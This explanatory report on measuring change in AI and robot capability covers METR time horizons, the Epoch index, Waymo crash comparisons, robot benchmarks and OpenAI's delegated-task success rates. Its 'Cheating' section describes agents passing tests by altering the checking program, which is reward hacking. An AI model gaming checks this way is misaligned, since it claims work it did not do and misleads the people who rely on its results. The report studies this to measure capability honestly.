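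The scaffold and the software around it also affect the measured horizon. In January METR also moved its tests from its own system to one built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Some of this is random variation between runs. Still, a horizon a third longer than another model's is weak evidence of a difference in capability unless the same people tested both models in the same way.

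### Too few long tasks

Critics of the time horizon often point out that its highest values rest on very little data. The original suite had 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

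METR has responded by adding longer tasks, and the first additions reduced the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on Time Horizon 1.1. But long tasks are expensive to time, because it means paying experts to spend days on each one. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. METR has therefore eased the shortage of hard tasks partly by using tasks whose difficulty is less certain.

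### Whose working time?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's group of human testers "exceedingly small" and biased, and says METR has been less open about this than about its other limitations. METR now describes the testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It also thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the testers lack the background of someone who does the job every day. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

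Better-motivated testers might also have done better. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different measure of a model's horizon, the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's testers. If people with stronger incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon would be only 36 minutes. But that assumption delayed the estimated date at which AI would match people only from early to late 2026.

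The objection casts more doubt on the horizons than on their growth rate. If every human time on the chart were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon. This would delay the trend by one doubling, or about four months, without changing the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time too. This could easily happen, because METR's human times for long tasks are mostly estimates.

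Some critics think human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but argues that the study rests on a flawed premise. Ord is more favourable in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), though he points out that AI systems can fail at simple spatial puzzles and can quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time. Human time therefore can't explain every improvement in AI, but Ord still finds the trend clear enough to suggest that METR is measuring something real. Ord's view seems the better one, provided nobody uses the horizon to predict success on a particular task.

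### Tidy tasks and a low bar

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's list of how they differ from ordinary work: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have a penalty for mistakes. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for instance, agents working on their own complete an estimated 46% of real research tasks that take two to four hours, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

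Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He is right that a forecast about jobs would require much more evidence than the chart. But the chart can still show that models have improved at well-specified software tasks, and METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points.

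In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticizes the 50% success rate, arguing that generative AI's main problem has been reliability, which a chart drawn at 50% doesn't address. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success rates. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but similar growth rates wouldn't narrow the gap between the levels. Even between 50% and 80%, Claude Opus 4.5's horizons differed by more than a factor of ten. A traveller who needs 99% success has no direct measurement of the horizon at that level.

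### Cheating

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by altering the program that checks its answer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR changed or removed some tasks partly because they were easy to pass this way. It also uses keywords and language models to search the records of each run for signs of cheating, and has several people review the suspicious runs before it finalizes the scores.

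How METR scores runs in which a model cheats can matter more than any other choice it makes. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, or between four and five doublings. METR did not consider its estimates for that model robust.

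Neither way of scoring a run in which the agent cheated measures capability cleanly. Counting the run as a failure may understate what the agent can do, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. The cheating is evidence about what the agent tends to do, which a time horizon isn't meant to measure. The lower figure, which counts cheating as failure, is more useful for deciding whether to delegate, because a traveller gains nothing from an agent that marks a trip as booked without booking it.

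### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI has another answer to saturation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks without needing to know how long the tasks take people. The method assumes that each model has a single level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. It then predicts the model's score on that benchmark as

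score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores together. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, models released between them can link the two by sharing some benchmarks with each. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting GPT-5 at 150.

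On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 130 would score 12% and a model at 150 would score 88%. Models at 160 and 170 would score 98% and 99.8%, so the benchmark would hardly separate them. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and the same steepness, they would score 27% and 73%. The index can therefore keep rising after individual tests have saturated, as long as people keep writing harder ones.

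A single number hides uneven abilities, though. A model that improved a lot at mathematics but not at using a browser would still score higher on the index, and the traveller might see no difference in her bookings. The index also shares the flaws of the tests it combines, including their bias toward answers that are easy to check.

Points on the index are hard to interpret on their own. Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's chart. A rise of 15 points in a year would then correspond to three doublings. He thinks people have misused this rule to claim that models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, when company records of real work show much shorter lengths.

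### Anthropic's unreleased models

Public charts leave out models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. METR included some of these in an 11-week study, from August to October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It compared how fast Anthropic's own capability index rose before and after October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was a little more cautious, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

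Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that much of the evidence for the change comes from three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic had earlier estimated the change at about 1.7 times, and adding the newest models raised the estimate to 1.9. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

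METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to increased spending and other inputs. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. It acknowledges too that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

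Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Because METR saw the underlying data and isn't part of Anthropic, the 1.9 figure deserves some weight, but readers have to take the explanation for it largely on trust.

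The traveller can't use Anthropic's internal models, so the speed of progress inside the company is only an early warning for her. It suggests the next public release could be a bigger improvement than she would expect from the public trend.

### Measuring in money

Delegation depends on costs, which the time horizon leaves out. METR has tried to include them with an "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

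METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. From interviews and an AI model's estimates, METR worked out that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

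This measure can register partial improvements and doesn't depend on a pass mark, so it avoids one cause of saturation. But these results come from a single contest and a very uncertain estimate of human costs, so they may be weak evidence about other work.

### How often to check again

A doubling time can roughly indicate when to reconsider a refusal. With the slope from the Claude Opus 4.5 example, each doubling of the agent's horizon multiplies its odds of success on the same task by about 1.5. An agent that succeeds half the time would rise to 60% after one doubling and 69% after two. The next table uses a doubling time of 3.6 months.

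| Success rate now | Months until 80% | Months until 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 41 |
| 70% | 5 | 33 |
| 90% | already there | 21 |
| 95% | already there | 15 |

The traveller's agent succeeds on 95% of trips, so she would expect to wait about 15 months before handing over the contract trip. With a doubling time of seven months, she would wait well over two years. With the steeper curve from the Claude Mythos Preview example, in which each doubling also doubles the odds, she would wait under nine months at 3.6 months per doubling. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because booking travel isn't among METR's tasks, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work.

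Even people who study the trend closely have found it hard to predict how soon capabilities will arrive. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member concludes that forecasts for software engineering made in January 2026 already seem much too conservative only a month later. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. According to the later reports, GPT-6 Astra passed that well before the end of the year.

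The traveller should therefore use the table to decide which refusals to review first, and time the reviews around new releases. If her agent is just short of a threshold, one update could change the right decision, so it makes sense to retest it with each new version. If it is four or five doublings short, an annual check is probably enough. She also needs to know which model her agent runs on, because METR's trend follows the best models available, and an agent whose supplier hasn't changed the model for a year could be three doublings behind.

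## How is change in the capability of robots and driverless vehicles measured?

A traveller can retest an updated booking agent on a hundred old trips in an afternoon, stopping it before it pays. Robots take much longer to retest. If each trial of a warehouse picking robot takes ten minutes, including putting the objects back, fifty trials fill a working day. If the robot's true success rate is 90%, chance alone can easily produce anything from 41 to 49 successes, so a rise from 45 to 48 after an update is weak evidence that the robot has improved.

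A worn gripper or a camera knocked out of place can lower a robot's score even when its software hasn't changed. On a road, a failed trial can injure somebody, and the worst failures are too rare to show up in a short test. Results also hold only for the operating domain they come from. Waymo notes that the cities in its safety data get no appreciable snow, so neither its record nor the human record it uses for comparison covers driving in snow.

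### Interventions per mile

Developers of driverless cars usually first test them with a person at the wheel who takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers call a takeover a *disengagement*. California required companies that tested there to report their disengagements every year, and journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

In the 2019 table, the Chinese company Baidu ranked first with about 18,000 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with about 13,000. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles and recorded six disengagements, while Waymo had recorded 110 in about 1.45 million miles. A 95% interval for a count of six runs from about 2 to 13, so Baidu's interval is 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, which includes Waymo's figure.

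More miles wouldn't have made the comparison fair. A cautious safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a company can improve its figure by testing on easier streets. Necessary takeovers are also hard to tell from unnecessary ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't, including how other road users would have reacted, and the answer depends on the model used.

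Salako and Muhammad also show that an analyst who is trying to be conservative can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if the log doesn't distinguish between two kinds of safety monitor failure. The monitor may intervene needlessly, or it may miss a real hazard.

Interventions per mile also stop working as a measure when the car has no safety driver. A driverless Waymo can request advice from remote staff, but that isn't the same as a person taking the wheel. The measure is most useful within one company, for comparing software versions on the same routes with the same instructions to drivers.

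### Crashes per million miles

Once a car operates without a human driver, the main measure is its crash rate compared with that of human drivers. Analysts divide the car's crashes per mile by human drivers' crashes per mile. A ratio of 0.32 means the car has 68% fewer crashes per mile.

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order, but it doesn't require them to report mileage. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the US research body IIHS (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety), only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

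*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the newest independent comparison, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, they had 736 crashes. Many were trivial, because companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would not. The researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

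They compared these 64 crashes, over about 50 million miles, with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas over 222 billion miles. They left out freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
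| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Hits the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The overall reduction is far too large to be chance, but the lower rows are less certain. With only three crashes involving cyclists, the true rate could be well below the human one or several times above it. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes in about half a million miles, which is too little data to judge.

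No Waymo crash in the study killed anyone, but this is weak evidence about the cars' fatal crash rate. Human drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over 50 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have none about a third of the time.

Kusano and colleagues published the latest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, using Waymo's data from 56.7 million miles. In its summary of the paper, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

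Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. A 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction would be between 85% and 99% if the benchmark were exactly right. Waymo still doesn't test deaths separately because it has driven too few miles.

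Waymo has an interest in these results, but it takes its crash data from the federal reports and publishes the data behind the comparison, so outsiders can check the calculation. The IIHS study, which selected crashes differently, also found a large reduction.

### Choosing the human benchmark

Human drivers' crash rate is harder to establish than Waymo's. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo raises its benchmark by about 47% to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Its benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles exceed the IIHS benchmarks by about the same percentage, but its San Francisco benchmark is more than five times as high.

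Geography probably explains much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland. Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. Waymo's method better reflects where its cars drive, but it requires more modelling. National estimates of unreported crashes also may not fit San Francisco.

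The choice of benchmark affects the estimated size of the benefit more than whether there is one. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS rates imply about 76% fewer. The two analyses also count Waymo's injury crashes differently, so dividing Waymo's rate from one by the human rate from the other would give a meaningless result.

Another dispute is about empty robotaxis, which have no driver or passenger to injure. In the IIHS comparison, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good reason to think empty cars explain only part of Waymo's lower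 injury rate.

The human averages also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. They are the right baseline for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving, but a sober, attentive driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a stricter one. Insurance data provide a partial test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver-assistance features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study doesn't isolate attentive drivers.

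Crash rates can also mislead when their units differ. Waymo notes that the US had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 *crashed vehicles*, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet's crash count is nearly a count of its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look about 75% worse than it should.

### Companies that don't publish mileage

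Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate, which does not require mileage. He used a language model to sort 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Drivers risk this kind of crash when making the left turn that Levy and Murnane thought was too hard to automate. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common.

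This method can include every operator that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them is safe, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Jang also warns that the classification of turning crashes depends on the language model, since the federal records don't contain enough detail to check it.

Companies also record operators differently in the federal data. Waymo lists its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, listed a remote one, so a researcher who selects only "none" gets almost nothing but Waymo crashes. Towing is a poor sign of severity because fleets tow cars that can't resume driving on their own, even after minor damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

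Baidu's Apollo Go runs robotaxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. The Standing General Order covers only vehicles on US roads, so studies based on it can't measure Apollo Go's safety. Researchers also can't infer from Waymo's record whether Apollo Go is safer or more dangerous than local drivers. A fair comparison would still require Apollo Go's driverless miles, a complete list of its crashes and a human benchmark from the same streets.

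### Has the driving improved?

A low crash rate shows that Waymo's cars have performed well, but it doesn't show that they are improving. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and it fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, which is encouraging. But the 2023 figure is based on 16 crashes, and its 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.8 includes the 2024 figure.

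Waymo mostly pools all its driverless miles, across many versions of its software. The pooled data include enough crashes for a precise average, but that average responds slowly to change. About a fifth of the 271.3 million miles date from April to June 2026. If a bad update had doubled the rate of injury crashes for those three months, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Anyone deciding whether to trust the current version needs recent results as well as the total.

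### Growth of the operating domain

If a company's cars take on harder driving and still crash at the same rate, they have improved, but the crash rate alone doesn't show it. Waymo's driverless mileage in the IIHS study grew from about 0.5 million miles in 2022 to 40 million in 2024, but mileage is a poor measure of capability because a company can drive more miles simply by buying more cars. Driving in new kinds of places and conditions is better evidence.

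Waymo (2026) reported in June that it had joined up its service area around San Francisco Bay, begun airport trips and driven enough in Atlanta for a statistically significant comparison, while its overall safety results stayed about the same. Steady safety results across a wider domain suggest that the cars can do more.

A domain can also shrink. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted its new freeway driving in May 2026, after its cars entered closed construction zones, and then recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall notice listed at least 13 incidents. In November, after more such incidents, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the US. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was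 still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so the freeway problem could not have shown up in it. Even if the comparison had included freeways, the problem would have added no crashes, because the cars drove where no car should be but hit nobody.

Waymo's handling of school buses shows a similar gap. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles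 over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo saying it had received no citations since March. A passenger could reasonably accept the crash figures and still think Waymo should keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day.

Flooding caused a recall too. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that drove into a flooded section of a 40-mph road in April 2026. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions that day, which reduced the operating domain until engineers could improve the cars' response. A measure of domain growth should therefore add new places and conditions and subtract those that a company gives up.

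Public crash statistics depend on companies reporting honestly, especially about their worst crashes. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. The crash led Cruise to stop driverless operations that month, and regulators later found that the company had not fully reported what happened.

### Structured driving tests

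Structured tests can find some problems before the public takes the risk, whereas road records come only afterwards. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that an outside examiner can run without seeing the car's software. One resembles a driving-licence exam, with set situations, such as another car cutting in, at several levels of danger. It can reveal a basic weakness, but a developer could prepare for these situations.

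The other test puts the car in simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate. Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary traffic that the simulation would have to cover an enormous distance, so the testers make them more common and then correct the estimate for the change, a technique called *importance sampling*. If an event has probability p in normal traffic and q in the test, each resulting crash counts as p/q of a crash.

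Suppose a reckless cut-in happens on one mile in 10,000 in normal traffic, and testers raise that to one mile in ten in a simulation. Each crash that results counts as a thousandth of a crash. Fifty such crashes in 10,000 test miles correspond to 0.05 in 10,000 ordinary miles, or five per million. If real drivers cut in more often than the testers assume, or behave differently from the simulated drivers when they do, the estimated crash rate will be wrong.

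*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. It reports a crash about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The human rate it uses, 1.86 per million miles, is close to the national rate of crashes. Counting the vehicles involved in crashes instead would lower the ratio to about 1,300. The software also received perfect information about its surroundings, so the test left out mistakes in perception.

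Waymo similarly simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result suggests that Waymo's cars could prevent deaths, but the simulations don't cover any new kinds of crash that driverless cars might cause.

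### Test courses and competitions for other robots

Most robots don't accumulate millions of comparable miles as driverless vehicles can. For robots that search collapsed buildings or deal with bombs, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed standard tests that break the work into small tasks. A robot might repeatedly cross angled ramps, climb stairs or inspect objects while its operator watches only through its cameras. Laboratories can build many of the courses cheaply from wood, and because a course stays the same for years, a buyer can compare a new robot with an old one. The score measures the robot and its operator together, so better operator training can raise it without any change to the machine.

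Competitions test more of a job at once, but their organisers tend to change the rules. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, robots attempted disaster-response tasks such as opening doors, turning valves and climbing stairs. At the 2013 trials, the robots did each task separately, with up to 30 minutes per task, and most of the robots were on safety ropes. At the 2015 finals, they had an hour to complete a course of eight tasks, without ropes and with a deliberately unreliable radio link. Three teams completed all eight, the fastest in under 45 minutes, while several other robots fell over. The finals were harder than the trials, so comparing the two years' scores would understate the improvement.

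Amazon's picking contest, which ran from 2015 to 2017, had the same problem. The 2015 winner took 10 of 12 requested items from a shelf in 20 minutes. The 2016 winner picked about 100 items an hour, compared with around 400 for a person, and failed on about one pick in six. In 2017, half the items were new to the teams, who saw them less than an hour before their run. This made the contest more like warehouse work, but it also meant that a better robot could have scored lower in 2017 than a worse one had in earlier years.

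### New objects and new rooms

Recent tests show that robots that handle objects can do much worse in settings they have not practised in. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. In 2025 Kim, Finn and Liang reported that their OpenVLA-OFT model succeeded on 97.1% of attempts after training on demonstrations of the same tasks with the same objects and scenes. Later that year *LIBERO-Plus* tested several models after changing details such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position, and found that success could fall from 95% to below 30%.

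Longer household tasks are harder still. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robots on 50 of them in simulated homes, and the winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Its robot could learn from human demonstrations of every task, so the score doesn't measure how well it would do on an unfamiliar chore.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested its robots in real homes that were not in the training data. Its 2025 model, π0.5, could tidy unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, though it still made mistakes. After training in about 100 places, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home. This is better evidence of general ability than a high score on LIBERO, but the company chose the tasks and homes.

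### Why there is no single trend line

In July 2025, METR tried to extend its time-horizon measure beyond software. It included Tesla's driver-assistance system, using crowd-sourced records of how far the cars went between takeovers. The system's time horizon doubled about every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year), compared with about every seven months for software tasks. This suggests slower progress in driving, but the estimate has all the weaknesses of interventions per mile, and it describes a Level 2 system.

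The capability of robots in general can't yet be tracked meaningfully on a single trend line. The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its physical difficulty, since finding a key in a full pocket takes a few seconds but is very hard for a robot. The available scores also measure different things, including crashes per mile, items per hour and partial credit for housework. Epoch AI can place language models on a common scale because many of them are given the same tests. But driverless cars can't be tested on picking items, and robots that could share a test often have different arms, cameras and operators, which makes their scores hard to compare.

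Change can be plotted separately for each kind of work if somebody keeps the test fixed. The warehouse manager could set aside a box of 50 objects and test each update on them with the same robot, lighting and time limit. She should also test each update on some objects the robot has never handled, and record those results separately. If the robot improves only on the familiar objects, she has little reason to send it to an aisle with different stock.

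## How well do test scores predict results on real delegated work?

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to AI agents, and on 18 November 2026 the company published estimates of how often the agents finish it. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Because people at OpenAI needed this work done, the figures are closer than benchmark scores to what a delegator wants to know.

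### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI described its basic method in September. An AI system classified the outcome of each session, and OpenAI used the estimated time a person would need as a stand-in for difficulty. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that the time bands are based on estimated effort. METR, by contrast, paid people to attempt many of its tasks and timed them.

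In September OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly distort the success rate. Suppose 32 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 38 clearly fail and 30 are unclear. Dropping the unclear ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 32% to 62%.

Assignments that appear finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October had a similar problem. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

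However, the November rates count only what agents did without help. In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was also true in March, when agents alone completed 13%, then agents and researchers together completed more than 26%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI revised its method between the two reports, but someone willing to steer an agent can clearly expect a higher success rate than agents achieve alone.

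### Deciding by kind of task

The rates behind the averages differ widely between kinds of work. OpenAI gives the rates for monitoring training runs, launching them and writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the same report, gives the other two rates.

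| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

A researcher can't decide whether to use an agent from a single success rate, because the decision depends on the kind of task and the cost of a failure. Suppose a task costs her 100 to do herself and 20 to delegate, and that she catches none of the agent's failures in time. If a failure costs her 100, because she only has to do the task herself after all, the delegation threshold is 20% and every kind of task in the table is worth delegating. If a failure costs 200, the threshold is 60%, and only monitoring and technical questions qualify. If she relied on the two-to-four-hour average of 46%, she would wrongly do those two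 herself as well.

Monitoring a training run can be riskier to delegate than a task the agent fails more often, because overlooking a fault may waste days of expensive computing. If that costs the researcher 1,000, the threshold for leaving the agent unsupervised is 92%, well above its 79% success rate. She might still let it write inference code, where it fails three times in four, if good automatic checks reject the bad attempts.

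OpenAI's researchers may value agents that often fail alone partly because they lose little when an agent fails. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, so the exact percentage means little. The cost of delegating also includes running the agents, which at list prices came to $2,400 a day for the median researcher in October.

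### Naam's sixteen minutes

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what agents can do. He estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real work. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after raising the company's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, is about 9 minutes.

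Naam compares these lengths with estimates he derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb for converting it into METR's 80% horizon. The estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the corresponding lengths. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, is off by a factor of more than 100.

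A rough check supports the 16 minutes. The curve that METR uses for its time horizon can be drawn through OpenAI's two published rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands. This gives:

| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes |
| October 2026 | 16 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The October value isn't adjusted for impossible tasks, so its exact match with Naam's adjusted figure is a coincidence. Still, the match shows that his result doesn't depend on an unusual interpretation of the data.

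The table also bears on his claim that real-world ability at 80% success is growing much more slowly than the charts predict. On these curves, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, although METR expected horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds. However, both 80% values lie far outside the bands used to calculate them, so the slow growth could come from the shape of the curve.

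### Whose hours, and which tasks?

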